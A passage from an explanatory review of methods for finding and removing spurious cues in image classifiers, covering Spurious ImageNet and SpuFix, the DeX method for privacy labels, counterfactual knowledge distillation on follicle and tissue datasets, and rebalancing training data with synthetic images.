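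The test doesn't establish exactly which feature the classifiers respond to. Many of the photographs found for "hummingbird" show red flowers instead of feeders, and the image grown from grey also contains features of red flowers. Hummingbird feeders often have parts that imitate flowers, so the cue the labeller called "feeder" may be closer to "red flower shapes".

It also can't show how often the mistake happens, because the researchers selected photographs that the classifiers got wrong. The same is true of Spurious ImageNet, the dataset they built to compare classifiers. It has 75 photographs for each of 100 cues. To be included, a photograph had to be misclassified by at least two of the four classifiers, and two people had to confirm that it shows the cue but not the object. A new classifier is tested on photographs that had already misled others, and the four used to select them may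 be at a disadvantage.

#### Scoring other classifiers

Neuhaus and colleagues calculate an AUROC for each of the 100 classes and report the mean. The AUROC here is the chance that the classifier assigns a higher probability for the class to a random test image of that class than to a random cue-only photograph. Suppose it assigns hummingbird probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.60 to three images of hummingbirds, and 0.90, 0.80 and 0.10 to three photographs of feeders alone. The hummingbird image has the higher probability in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.78.

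A classifier can get a perfect score even if it misclassifies every cue-only photograph. If it gives every feeder 0.90 for "hummingbird" and every bird 0.99, the score is 1.0, although it labels every feeder "hummingbird". One of the stronger networks, a ConvNeXt-L, scores 0.93 for "quill" but labels more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill". For "puck", the score is 0.69 and all 75 cue-only photographs get the label. The puck is often too small to see in the training images, so the classifier has learned to recognize ice hockey players and the edge of the rink instead.

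The table gives the mean score for a few of the classifiers, before and after a correction called SpuFix.

| Classifier | Extra training data | Accuracy | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robust ResNet-50 | none | 57.4% | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 81.2% | 0.851 | 0.860 |
| ConvNeXt-L | none | 84.8% | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 | 0.913 |
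| ViT-B | none | 81.1% | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L (CLIP) | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 | 0.914 |
| EVA-G (CLIP) | several collections | 89.8% | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The robust classifier does much worse than the others. This is partly expected, because the researchers used its components to find both the cues and the photographs, so its score overstates how much ordinary classifiers rely on these cues.

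Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes, helps. One reason is that some of the cues, such as flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, are classes there, so the network has to learn to tell a flag from a flagpole. Adapting the network to the usual 1,000 classes removes part of the benefit, lowering the ViT-B's score from 0.931 to 0.917. Some classes, including "flagpole", still score close to 0.5 after this step, which is chance level.

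### Removing the cue's contribution to the score

SpuFix changes how the classifier adds up its score and needs no retraining. For each class, it removes the positive contributions of the components that people marked as spurious:

$$f_k^{\text{SpuFix}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l \in \mathcal{S}_k} \max\{\alpha_l(x),\, 0\},$$

where S_k is the set of spurious components for class k. An invented example with one component for the bird and one for the feeder shows the effect on the score for "hummingbird".

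| Photograph | Constant | Bird | Feeder | Score | Score with SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hummingbird at a feeder | 3 | 5 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| bee on a feeder | 3 | −2 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

If the score for "bee" is 4 in the second photograph and low in the first, the original classifier labels both photographs "hummingbird". With SpuFix, it labels both correctly.

Other classifiers have different neurons, so the components don't carry over directly. For each spurious component, Neuhaus and colleagues look for the direction in the new classifier's features that varies most closely with the component over the training images of the class. They then remove the positive part of that direction. This takes no new labels because it uses only the existing components and ImageNet's class labels.

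On the robust ResNet-50, SpuFix raised the mean score from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved 95 of the 100 classes. The score for "bookshop", whose cue is a storefront, rose from 0.33 to 0.93. Accuracy on the ordinary test set fell by 0.6 percentage points. Neuhaus and colleagues consider part of this loss welcome, because some cropped test images labelled "puck" or "balance beam" don't show the object, and the classifier had been using the cue to get them right.

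SpuFix and the dataset depend on the same components, so the improvement could be partly circular. To check this, the researchers collected 30 more photographs without using a classifier, ten each of bird feeders, buildings and canals without a gondola, and American flags without a flagpole. The robust classifier predicted the associated class for 21 of the 30 before SpuFix and 7 after it. The sample is small, but it is the best evidence that the correction works and the only indication of how often a cue misleads the classifier on photographs that were not selected for that purpose.

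The gains are much smaller for ordinary classifiers, typically about 0.01 and often less, and the test with 30 photographs didn't include them. Neuhaus and colleagues recommend SpuFix for any ImageNet model because it barely reduces accuracy. That is reasonable, but most of the problem remains after a rise from 0.919 to 0.925. SpuFix also can't make a classifier recognize a puck if it never learned what one looks like.

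### Graffiti in a newer classifier

The networks in this comparison date from 2023 or earlier, but Bender and colleagues also found graffiti among the cues for "freight car" when they audited a DINOv3 probe in 2026. DINOv3 learned without labels, so the association between graffiti and freight cars probably comes from the probe's single layer, which learned from ImageNet photographs of freight and passenger cars.

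Neuhaus and colleagues used real photographs of graffiti that misled older classifiers, while the DINOv3 result comes from generated edits. One binary probe also provides little evidence about how many of the 322 cues affect current classifiers, or about vision-language models that answer questions in free text.

The edited images also showed that some of the automatic names for the cues were wrong. The program CLIP-Dissect had named the directions that Bender and colleagues ranked, but the directions it called "bin" and "travelling" changed the body of the car, which is the task feature.

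### Cues proposed by language models

An auditor can use a model to describe an image and then test each thing in the description, instead of naming directions afterwards. *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations* (Baia and Cavallaro, 2025) does this for classifiers that label photographs as private or public. People disagree about this label, so it is hard to say in advance which features are part of its meaning.

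Their method, DeX, doesn't generate images. It edits the embedding, the list of numbers that represents an image inside a model trained on both pictures and text:

1. A vision-language model, InstructBLIP, describes the image.
2. A language model, Vicuna, reduces the description to short tags, such as "woman" or "romantic moment".
3. DeX forms every combination of up to three tags.
4. For each combination c, it subtracts a matching direction from the image embedding x.
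5. If the classifier's answer changes from "private" to "public", the combination counts as an explanation. DeX then selects up to three explanations that combine a confident new answer with a small change and differ from one another.

The direction is the difference between the embeddings of two texts, one that mentions the tags and one that doesn't, scaled to length 1:

$$\hat{x} = x - e_c, \qquad e_c = \frac{E_T(\text{text with } c) - E_T(\text{neutral text})}{\lVert E_T(\text{text with } c) - E_T(\text{neutral text}) \rVert}.$$

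Subtracting a tag only approximately removes it. When Baia and Cavallaro subtracted "baby" from an image, the image also became less similar to "one year old", while its similarity to unrelated tags stayed about the same. This makes sense because both tags describe the same child. But if two different things usually appear together, their directions may also overlap, which would cause the entanglement problem even though this method doesn't use a generator.

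#### How often the proposals are wrong

Baia and Cavallaro checked the tags with a separate image tagger, which confirmed 75% to 77% of those in the selected explanations. Some of the rest are probably mistakes by InstructBLIP, which can describe things that aren't in the picture. Others, such as "well-being", may be reasonable descriptions that an image tagger wouldn't produce. For CounTEX, an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of concepts, the tagger confirmed only 35% of the three main concepts on one dataset and 15% on the other.

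The language models also leave things out of the tags. In one example, the description mentioned six people around a table, but the tags included only objects such as the furniture, cups and backpacks. DeX therefore never tested whether the people led to the "private" label, and Baia and Cavallaro suspect that the presence of people alone is sometimes enough for that label.

Another source of error is that a classifier may change its answer after almost any edit. DeX found at least one explanation for 99% of the correctly classified private images in PrivacyAlert and 92% of those in VISPR. An image with ten tags has 175 combinations of up to three, so DeX has many chances to change the classifier's answer. As a baseline, the researchers added 200 random vectors to each embedding instead.

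| Confidence in the new answer | PrivacyAlert, images flipped by noise | VISPR, images flipped by noise |
|---|---|---|
| at least 0.5 | 22% | 46% |
| at least 0.7 | 3% | 26% |

On PrivacyAlert, noise rarely produces a confident change, so a confident explanation is probably informative about the tags. On VISPR, noise produces a confident change for a quarter of the images, so an individual explanation is weaker evidence. The comparison also depends on the noise moving the embedding about as far as a tag does.

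#### Bias in a subjective label

Baia and Cavallaro grouped the explanations by topic to look for patterns across a whole dataset. The explanations for PrivacyAlert were mostly about nudity, sexual content and intimate moments, while those for VISPR covered a wider range, including documents, smartphones, cars with visible number plates and people at events. Baia and Cavallaro call the narrow range in PrivacyAlert a thematic bias, but caution that other topic model settings might give different groups.

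This bias differs from the watermark on apples. Nudity is plausibly part of what people mean by "private", so it is a task feature, but the dataset contains little else. A classifier trained on PrivacyAlert could miss a photograph of a passport without using any spurious cue. Baia and Cavallaro propose adding more varied images but didn't test whether this helps. Running the PrivacyAlert classifier on VISPR's photographs of passports and identity cards would test whether the narrow range of training images causes errors.

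## Retraining on counterfactuals that a teacher has labelled

The audits of COVID-19, skin and eye classifiers identified cues, but the researchers did not retrain the classifiers. SpuFix changed some ImageNet classifiers, but only by subtracting a cue's contribution from the score. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) edits training images until the classifier changes its answer, asks a teacher whether the correct label changed too, and retrains the classifier on the edited images with the teacher's labels. "Distillation" usually means training one model, the student, to reproduce the judgements of another.

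### A classifier for rat ovaries

*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (Bender, Anders and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method after a problem at the chemical company BASF. To test whether a chemical harms reproduction, toxicologists count the follicles in rat ovaries. They count primordial follicles, which have a single layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, separately from growing follicles, which have more than one layer. Counting by hand is slow, so the researchers examined a detector that had been trained on 1,600 rat follicles and had high test accuracy.

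Heatmaps did not show the detector using the cell layers, or what it used instead. The researchers then trained a classifier on images of cut-out follicles and edited the images until its answer changed. The edits changed the follicles' size but not their cell layers.

In the later Follicles dataset, which has 1,507 images, a classifier could easily learn to go by size. Calling every large follicle "growing" and every small one "primordial" would be right for 1,235 images, or 82%. But if a chemical stunted the follicles without changing their stage, a classifier that went by size could miscount them, and the toxicologists would draw the wrong conclusion about the chemical.

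### One round of CFKD

The method needs a trained classifier, its training images, a search algorithm for counterfactuals and a teacher. One round works as follows:

1. Take a training image with label y and search for an edit that makes the classifier give the other label.
2. Show the original and the edit to the teacher. If the teacher agrees that the label changed, the edit is a true counterfactual. If only the classifier changed its answer, it is a false counterfactual.
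3. Add each false counterfactual to the training data with the original label y.
4. Retrain the classifier on the enlarged dataset.
5. Make counterfactuals of the validation images with the retrained classifier, and record the share that the teacher accepts as true.

For the follicles, an edit that removes the extra granulosa cells from a growing follicle is a true counterfactual, because it makes the follicle primordial. If an edit only enlarges a primordial follicle, the follicle is still primordial. The edited image is then a false counterfactual and goes into the training data with the label "primordial".

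The versions of the method differ in two ways. In 2023, Bender and colleagues also added the true counterfactuals, with the new label, whereas Delzer and Bender discard them. The 2023 version continued each search until the classifier was 80% confident in the new answer. Training on an image that lies exactly on the classifier's decision boundary hardly moves the boundary, but an image edited too far loses its connection to the original.

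A human teacher sees the two images side by side on a web page and clicks one of two buttons. To save time, a program can first cluster similar edits so that the teacher can reject a whole cluster at once.

Most experiments use a model as the teacher instead. This "oracle" is a second network that learned the same task from images without the spurious correlation, and an edit counts as false if the oracle's answer stays the same. Another automatic teacher uses a mask M that is 1 on the pixels of the task feature and −1 elsewhere. For an original x and an edit x̃, it looks at the sign of

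$$\sum_i \lvert x_i - \tilde{x}_i \rvert \, M_i ,$$

which is positive if most of the change falls on the task feature.

### Why false counterfactuals land in the rare groups

Suppose 1,000 images of Squares have the usual skew, and the classifier relies only on the background.

| Square | Background | Images at the start | False counterfactuals added | Images after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
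| dark | dark | 490 | 0 | 490 |
| dark | bright | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| bright | dark | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| bright | bright | 490 | 0 | 490 |

To make the classifier answer "bright" for one of the 490 dark squares on dark backgrounds, the search has to brighten the background. The square is still dark, so the teacher labels the edited image "dark". The edited image is a dark square on a bright background, which puts it in one of the two rare groups. Edits of the 490 bright squares on bright backgrounds end up in the other rare group in the same way. The table leaves out edits of the few images that started in the rare groups because they hardly affect the totals.

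If an edit brightens the square as well as the background, the teacher agrees that the label changed. The dataset already has plenty of bright squares on bright backgrounds, so Delzer and Bender leave out the true counterfactuals.

The table assumes that every search succeeds and changes only the background. If only half of them did, each rare group would have 255 images, and the correlation between background and label would still fall from 0.96 to about 0.32. A classifier could then gain something by using the background.

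Group reweighting also balances the groups, but by giving the same ten images more weight. CFKD adds hundreds of new images, each with its square in a different place, so the classifier can't simply memorise them.

#### When a rare group is empty

Group reweighting can't help if a rare group is empty, but CFKD can still run because it makes new images from the common groups. Bender and colleagues tested this in 2023 on faces labelled as blond or not, with a planted copyright tag, brightness shift or colour shift that matched the label in up to 100% of the training images. Without correction, accuracy on balanced test images fell as low as 50%, or chance. CFKD raised accuracy for all three cues, bringing it closer to the oracle's 91%.

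The objection about generators matters most here. The generator's training data contains no blond people with the wrong kind of tag, so it has to combine two features that never occurred together. That is easy when the cue is a tag in the corner or a uniform background. But if every collapsed lung in the training data had a chest drain, the generator might change both at once. The teacher would then accept the edit as true, and the round would add nothing to the empty group. The planted cues in these experiments were all easy to separate from the task feature, so the experiments don't show how often this would happen with a cue like the drain.

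### Choosing a model by feedback accuracy

After each round, someone has to decide whether the new classifier is better than the last. Accuracy on the validation images is a poor guide because they have the same bias as the training images. CFKD uses the share from step 5 instead, which Bender and colleagues call feedback accuracy:

$$\text{feedback accuracy} = \frac{\text{validation counterfactuals that the teacher accepts}}{\text{all validation counterfactuals}}.$$

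If the teacher accepts 30 of 200 edits before retraining and 170 afterwards, feedback accuracy rises from 15% to 85%. Measuring it doesn't require cue labels or many images from the rare groups. In the 2023 test with a brightness shift that matched the label in every training image, feedback accuracy moved in the same direction as accuracy on balanced test images, while validation accuracy moved in the opposite direction. On images of colorectal tissue with a planted difference in staining, feedback accuracy peaked in the same round as test accuracy, but validation accuracy did not.

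However, feedback accuracy is only as reliable as the search that makes the edits. On Squares, for example, DiME's edits mostly changed the square although the classifier relied on the background. A teacher would accept most of these edits as true, so feedback accuracy would be high even though the classifier still used the shortcut.

### Results with 1,000 images

In 2025, Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. They used the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) to search for counterfactuals and, in most cases, an oracle as the teacher. Four of the datasets had 1,000 images each, 98% of which followed the cue. CFKD raised average group accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5% on Squares, from 55.3% to 78.7% on Camelyon17, from 51.3% to 79.6% on smiles with a watermark, from 72.7% to 79.1% on hair colour, and from 65.9% to 83.9% on Follicles.

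The edits also changed after retraining, from altering the background, the watermark, make-up and follicle size to altering the square, the facial expression, the hair and the granulosa cells. This fits the explanation that CFKD removed the shortcut, although the examples come from the same search that produced the training images.

CFKD also improved classifiers trained on data with no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues suggest that it removed other cues that nobody knew about. Another explanation is that the oracle had learned from a larger dataset than the student, so its labels passed on information that the student's 1,000 images did not contain. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. If the second is, part of the gain on the biased datasets may also come from the oracle's extra data.

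The gains were smaller for classifiers built on UNI, a foundation model for pathology. On Camelyon17, CFKD raised average group accuracy from 70.6% to 75.2% when only a linear layer was trained on top of UNI, and from 67.9% to 70.6% when UNI itself was trained further. A small network trained from scratch started lower, at 55.3%, but ended higher, at 78.7%. UNI therefore gave some protection from the colour cast before CFKD was applied.

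### Changing the teacher or the search

To test whether the choice of teacher matters, Bender and colleagues ran one round on a version of Squares in which 80% of the images followed the cue. The oracle, human and mask teachers all improved the classifier, the oracle most. A teacher that decided at random reduced the classifier to chance level.

Bender and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge and not from having more images. Their test with a random teacher shows that wrong labels can ruin the classifier, but it is a weaker control for the value of the teacher, because a random teacher adds errors as well as removing knowledge. A better comparison would give every edited image the label of its original, with no teacher. On Squares, where nearly all the edits are probably false, that might work almost as well as using a teacher.

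The choice of search also has a large effect. The table shows average group accuracy after CFKD with four different algorithms.

| Dataset | No retraining | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 88.1 | 94.5 |
| Smile with watermark | 51.4 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 79.6 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 78.7 |

ACE and DiME brought no gain on Squares. On Camelyon17, only SCE helped, and DiME and FastDiME made the classifier worse. But ACE did as well as SCE on the watermarked faces, so SCE's advantage over ACE depends on the dataset.

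A search that reveals a planted cue well doesn't always help to remove it, and a dominant rate measured on one classifier is a poor predictor of how useful the edits will be as training data. In the earlier tests, FastDiME and SCE changed the dominant feature of the Camelyon17 classifier about equally often, with dominant rates of 64.5% and 64.8%. Retraining on FastDiME's edits lowered accuracy by 4.5 points, while retraining on SCE's raised it by 23.4. On Squares, FastDiME had a dominant rate of only 7.4%, yet its edits repaired most of the damage. FastDiME's results on Squares varied widely from run to run, which may explain part of the mismatch.

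### The rival methods

In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared CFKD with four other ways to repair a classifier. Two of them, Group DRO and deep feature reweighting (DFR), give rare groups more weight. The other two, from the Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) family, look for the cue inside the network.

ClArC starts from images with cue labels. Within one class, it compares the network's activations on images with and without the cue, and computes a direction v that points from one group to the other. Staying within one class keeps the task feature out of v.

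Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then removes the cue from every image's activations a. If v has length 1 and z is the average activation of the images without the cue, it replaces a with

$$a' = a - v\,(v \cdot a) + v\,(v \cdot z).$$

Suppose the activations are two numbers, one for cell structure and one for tint. An image has activations (3, 4), v is (0, 1), and images without the cue have an average tint value of 1. P-ClArC changes (3, 4) to (3, 1). Every image then has the same tint value, so the later layers can't use it. If v points partly towards cell structure, P-ClArC also erases some of the information about cell structure, which the task needs.

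Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC) leaves the activations alone and retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity to the cue. If f is the network's output and λ the strength of the penalty, it minimises

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \,(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot v)^2 .$$

The penalty is zero when a small step along v doesn't change the output.

All four competing methods need cue labels for at least some of the images. Delzer and Bender first supplied the true cue labels, which a practitioner would rarely have.

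### Nine settings

The comparison uses a skewed version and an "asymmetric" version of each of four datasets, plus Follicles. In the skewed version, 98% of each class follows the cue. In the asymmetric version, one class is skewed and the other has an even mix of cue values, so there is one rare group instead of two. Every dataset except Follicles has 1,000 images, and each of its rare groups has eight training images and two validation images. CFKD ran for one round, with four edits per image, and retrained only the last layer. The table gives average group accuracy on the test images.

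| Setting | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smile | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smile, asymmetric | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Hair | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
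| Hair, asymmetric | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in six of the nine settings. Its results on hair colour stand out because gender is the most complicated cue in the comparison, and the other methods barely improved on the original classifier on that task.

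CFKD's lead is smaller for worst-group accuracy. It came first in four of the nine settings and RR-ClArC in three, and their means over all nine were 63.4% and 60.5%. On the skewed Camelyon17 data, CFKD reached 45.9% in the worst group, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC, 62.6% for P-ClArC and 53.9% for Group DRO. The cue in that dataset, the colour cast of a hospital's slides, is one of the more realistic in the comparison.

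#### The failure on asymmetric Camelyon17

On the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, CFKD left average group accuracy unchanged at 75.4% but lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, so gains in some groups must have offset losses in others. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy to 75.6% on the same data.

The asymmetric design gives CFKD fewer useful counterfactuals. Almost all images with one tint show healthy tissue, so the classifier can use that tint as a sign of health. Images with the other tint include many healthy and many cancerous ones, so the classifier has to look at the cells to separate them. The useful false counterfactuals are therefore cancer images that an edit has given the "healthy" tint. Edits of healthy images towards "cancer" mostly have to change the cells, and the teacher would accept those as true. But the same limit applies to the other three asymmetric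 datasets, where CFKD gained between 11 and 27 points.

SCE's difficulty with these slides may also have contributed. In the earlier tests on Camelyon17, SCE flipped the classifier's answer for only 53% of images. The edits, some to the cells and others to the colour, looked plausible to Delzer and Bender. Without expert knowledge of tissue images, however, they could not tell whether the edits were realistic or whether the oracle had labelled them correctly. An extensive search for better settings would have taken too much computing time, so the cause is still unknown.

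### How fair the comparison is

Delzer and Bender designed their experiment to imitate a medical project with little data, which puts DFR at a particular disadvantage. DFR's inventors recommend building its balanced set from images the network hasn't seen, but here it had to reuse training images. With eight images in each rare group, the balanced set had 4 × 8 = 32 images, and in most settings the network already classified all 32 correctly.

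The usual classification loss hardly changes the network in that situation. Its gradient with respect to the score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct label, so the gradient is 500 times smaller at p = 0.999 than at p = 0.5. DFR did much better on Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 images and the network misclassified 18.4% of them at the start. Group DRO had a similar problem, because Delzer and Bender applied it to networks that had already finished ordinary training, whereas people normally use it from the start of training. Both methods have worked well elsewhere with several hundred images in each rare group. The comparison is therefore better evidence about tiny rare groups than about reweighting in general.

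CFKD had help that the other methods lacked, because the oracle that labelled its edits had learned from a version of the data without the bias. Yet Delzer and Bender did not give DFR additional images, which they considered an unfair advantage. In 2023, Bender and colleagues called a teacher trained on unbiased data unsuitable for real use, since anyone who had that data should train the classifier on it directly.

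The oracle is a reasonable stand-in if a human expert could give the same labels. That is plausible for smiles and hair, but less certain for small patches of edited tissue, which a pathologist might find ambiguous or unrealistic. The evidence from human teachers comes from easier or less formal tests. People labelled edits of Squares and of the planted cues on faces. In 2023, the researchers themselves acted as the teacher for 300 edits of follicles, but they reported the result only through example images.

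Judging counterfactuals can also take longer than labelling the cue directly. Four edits for each of 1,000 images would give a human teacher up to 4,000 pairs to judge, or about 11 hours of work at ten seconds each. Labelling the cue in the 1,000 originals would take under three hours at the same speed, but the teacher would have to know the cue already.

#### Labels from automatic clustering

The competing methods need cue labels, which can be hard to obtain. Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. In four of the nine settings, including both versions of the hair-colour task, the labels were too poor to use. On the skewed smile data, SpRAy assigned 30 images to a rare group that actually had ten, and only 20% of them had the right cue label. Most of the usable labels came from clusters outlined by hand, because the automatic clustering algorithms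 nearly always failed.

Some clusters may have reflected cues that nobody planted. On Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped slides by a black bar that covered part of the image and appeared only with healthy tissue. On the hair-colour data, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender did not follow these up because they had no labels to measure the effect of a correction.

CFKD had the highest average group accuracy in four of the five settings with usable labels. Its lead over RR-ClArC on the skewed smile data grew from 11 to 23 points. It trailed every other method on asymmetric Camelyon17.

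#### Chance in choosing a model

RR-ClArC did better on the skewed Squares data with SpRAy's labels (86.8%) than with the true labels (79.6%). Slightly worse labels shouldn't help, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers picked the final model. They tried many settings for the two ClArC methods and kept the model with the best average group accuracy on validation images. With only two of these images in each rare group, a poor model can score best by chance. CFKD avoided this problem because the researchers chose its model by feedback accuracy and used mostly default settings.

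A lead of a few points in the table is therefore weak evidence. On Follicles, CFKD leads DFR by 1.2 points, but DFR had the higher worst-group accuracy, 70.8% against 66.7%. In a group of 24 test images, that gap would be one image.

### Evidence from one research group

Delzer and Bender call their paper a reproducibility study, but both co-authored the 2025 paper on CFKD. The two papers report CFKD scores that are identical to the first decimal place in the five settings they share, which suggests that the second paper reuses the first one's runs. Some of the other scores differ.

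| Setting | DFR, 2025 | DFR, 2026 | CFKD, both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | 52.1 | 52.1 | 94.5 |
| Smile | 53.0 | 57.5 | 79.6 |
| Hair | 77.5 | 73.1 | 79.1 |
| Camelyon17 | 71.9 | 63.2 | 78.7 |
| Follicles | 73.3 | 82.7 | 83.9 |

On Follicles, the uncorrected classifier's score also rose, from 65.9% to 72.5%, so CFKD's gain on that dataset shrinks from 18.0 to 11.4 points. Its lead over DFR falls from 10.6 points to 1.2. The gains on Squares and on the watermarked faces remain large despite these changes. Repeating the CFKD runs with new random starts would show how much its scores vary.

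*Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (Hackstein and Bender, 2025) extends CFKD to datasets in which one class is rare but no one deliberately added a shortcut. Hackstein and Bender argue that a small class produces shortcuts by chance. A yes-or-no feature that is unrelated to the label and present in half of all images has probability 2^(1−n) of taking the same value in all n images of the rare class. For ten images this is 1 in 512, so if a network could detect 5,000 such features, about ten would have the same value across the whole class by chance.

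They again used an oracle as the teacher, with 1,000 edited images. With 100 images of the rare class and 1,000 of the other, the F1 score (which combines precision with the share of the rare class that the classifier finds) rose from 77.6% to 89.6% on a smile task and from 87.8% to 92.0% on Camelyon17. The starting classifiers had already been trained on both classes equally often. Focal loss, a standard remedy that gives more weight to difficult images, reached 83.3% and 90.6% on the same two tasks.

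These gains may come from removing accidental shortcuts, as Hackstein and Bender believe, but the teacher also contributed labels based on a better dataset. We can't tell from the scores alone which cues, if any, the classifiers stopped using. The advantage shrank with more data, and with 200 images of cancer and 6,000 of healthy tissue, CFKD and the starting classifier both scored 91.5%.

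## Rebalancing the training data with edited images

Once an auditor knows the cue, developers can repair the classifier more simply than with CFKD, which needs a teacher to judge every edit. They can flip the cue in some of the training images, keep each image's label, and train on the originals and the edits together. In the invented archive of chest X-rays, they would erase the hospital's marker from pneumonia films and add it to healthy ones until the marker no longer predicted the diagnosis.

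Rebalancing with edited images should work if the edit changes only the cue, the original label still holds, and the classifier can't tell edited images from real ones. Entanglement can break the first two conditions together. For example, removing a pacemaker from an X-ray might also shrink the heart, so the label "enlarged heart" would no longer be correct. The third condition is harder to check because edited images that look perfect to a person may still contain traces that a network can detect.

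### How a classifier can get 1,940 of 1,960 images right

Suppose developers add 480 edited films to each of the archive's two groups of 10, so that all four groups have 490. A classifier that used only the marker would then get 980 of the 1,960 training films right, which is chance level.

But if the generator leaves faint traces in the films it edits and the classifier detects them, the classifier can still rely on the marker. It can predict pneumonia when a real film has the marker and when an edited film lacks it.

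| Group | Real films | Real films correct | Edited films | Edited films correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia, marker | 490 | 490 | 0 | 0 |
| pneumonia, no marker | 10 | 0 | 480 | 480 |
| healthy, marker | 10 | 0 | 480 | 480 |
| healthy, no marker | 490 | 490 | 0 | 0 |

This rule classifies 980 + 960 = 1,940 films correctly, or 99%, without using the lungs. A classifier that had learned to recognise pneumonia and classified 95% of the films correctly would get only 1,862 right, so training could easily favour the rule. New films from the hospital are all real, and on those the classifier would behave exactly as it did before the repair.

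CFKD also fills the rare groups with edited images and runs the same risk, but the accuracy Bender and colleagues report on unedited test images suggests that their classifiers mostly did not learn such a rule.

Developers could instead add the same number of edited films to all four groups. The marker and the diagnosis would then be unrelated among the edited films, so reading the marker in reverse would not help the classifier. But the classifier could still follow the marker on real films, where the marker matches the diagnosis 98% of the time, and learn to recognise pneumonia itself only in edited ones.

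### Keeping generated and real images apart

Qraitem, Saenko and Plummer (2023), in *From Fake to Real*, prove that no number of added images removes the problem from the data. Let Y be the label, B the cue and G the source of an image, either real or synthetic. However many synthetic images developers add to a biased dataset,

$$P(Y \mid B, G) \neq P(Y).$$

In the archive, for example, 98% of real films with the marker show pneumonia, compared with 2% of those without it. Adding synthetic films changes neither figure. For the label to be independent of the cue and the source taken together, both figures would have to equal the overall share of pneumonia, which is impossible because they differ. The proof assumes that developers keep all their real images and can't get more. It also concerns only the data, so a classifier that couldn't detect the source couldn't use the label's dependence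 on the cue and source together.

Their remedy has two stages:

1. Train the classifier on synthetic images only, with the same number in every group.
2. Continue training on the real images only.

In each stage, all the images come from the same source, so traces of the generator can't help to predict the label. The real images used in the second stage are still biased, so the classifier might relearn the shortcut from them. Developers can reduce this risk by using a method such as Group DRO in that stage.

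Qraitem and colleagues generated their images from scratch with Stable Diffusion, using a short description that named the cue and the class. These images probably differ more from real photographs than careful edits do. The researchers compared their method with the two ways of mixing described above, filling the small groups or adding a balanced synthetic set, and used the same number of synthetic images for all three. The table shows results on SpuCo Animals, a dataset of dogs and birds in which at least 95% of the training images have the background associated with their label.

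| Training images | Worst group, real test images | Average of groups, real test images | Worst group, synthetic test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| real only | 30.6 | 68.1 | |
| synthetic only | 51.2 | 77.0 | |
| mixed, small groups filled | 59.5 | 75.6 | 68.7 |
| mixed, balanced synthetic set added | 48.9 | 76.8 | 80.7 |
| real, then synthetic | 59.6 | 82.8 | |
| synthetic, then real | 72.6 | 83.4 | 89.2 |

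The classifier trained with an added balanced set did much better in its worst group on synthetic images than on real ones, as expected if it learned the task on synthetic images and kept part of the shortcut on real ones. But the two-stage classifier also did better on synthetic images, so some of the gap may exist only because these images are easier. Both mixed classifiers did far better than the one trained on real images alone. A classifier that fully followed the cue on real images would have scored close to zero in its worst group, so the rule from the 1,940 example describes a worst case that these classifiers did not reach.

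The synthetic images used in the first stage also have to be balanced. On faces where gender was correlated with smiling, worst-group accuracy was 58.9% without synthetic images and 82.3% with balanced ones. It was 77.6% when the descriptions left out gender, because Stable Diffusion doesn't generate equal numbers of men and women by itself. When the synthetic images had the same bias as the real ones, it was 69.6%. The method therefore needs a cue that someone can name and an image generator that can reliably produce it.

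Li, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations*, try to avoid labelling the cue. They find the regions of the training images that a classifier wrongly attends to and generate new training images from them. This still requires some way to decide which regions the classifier should not attend to.

Training on edited images alone would also avoid mixing them with unedited ones. *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that classifiers trained on realistic edits that flip a classifier's decision did well on unedited images. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 12% higher than with ordinary training.

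### Recombining objects and backgrounds

The idea of breaking a correlation by recombining parts of images is older than these methods. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, trained one network to draw an object's shape as a mask m, another to draw its texture f and a third to draw a background b. A fixed formula combines them, pixel by pixel:

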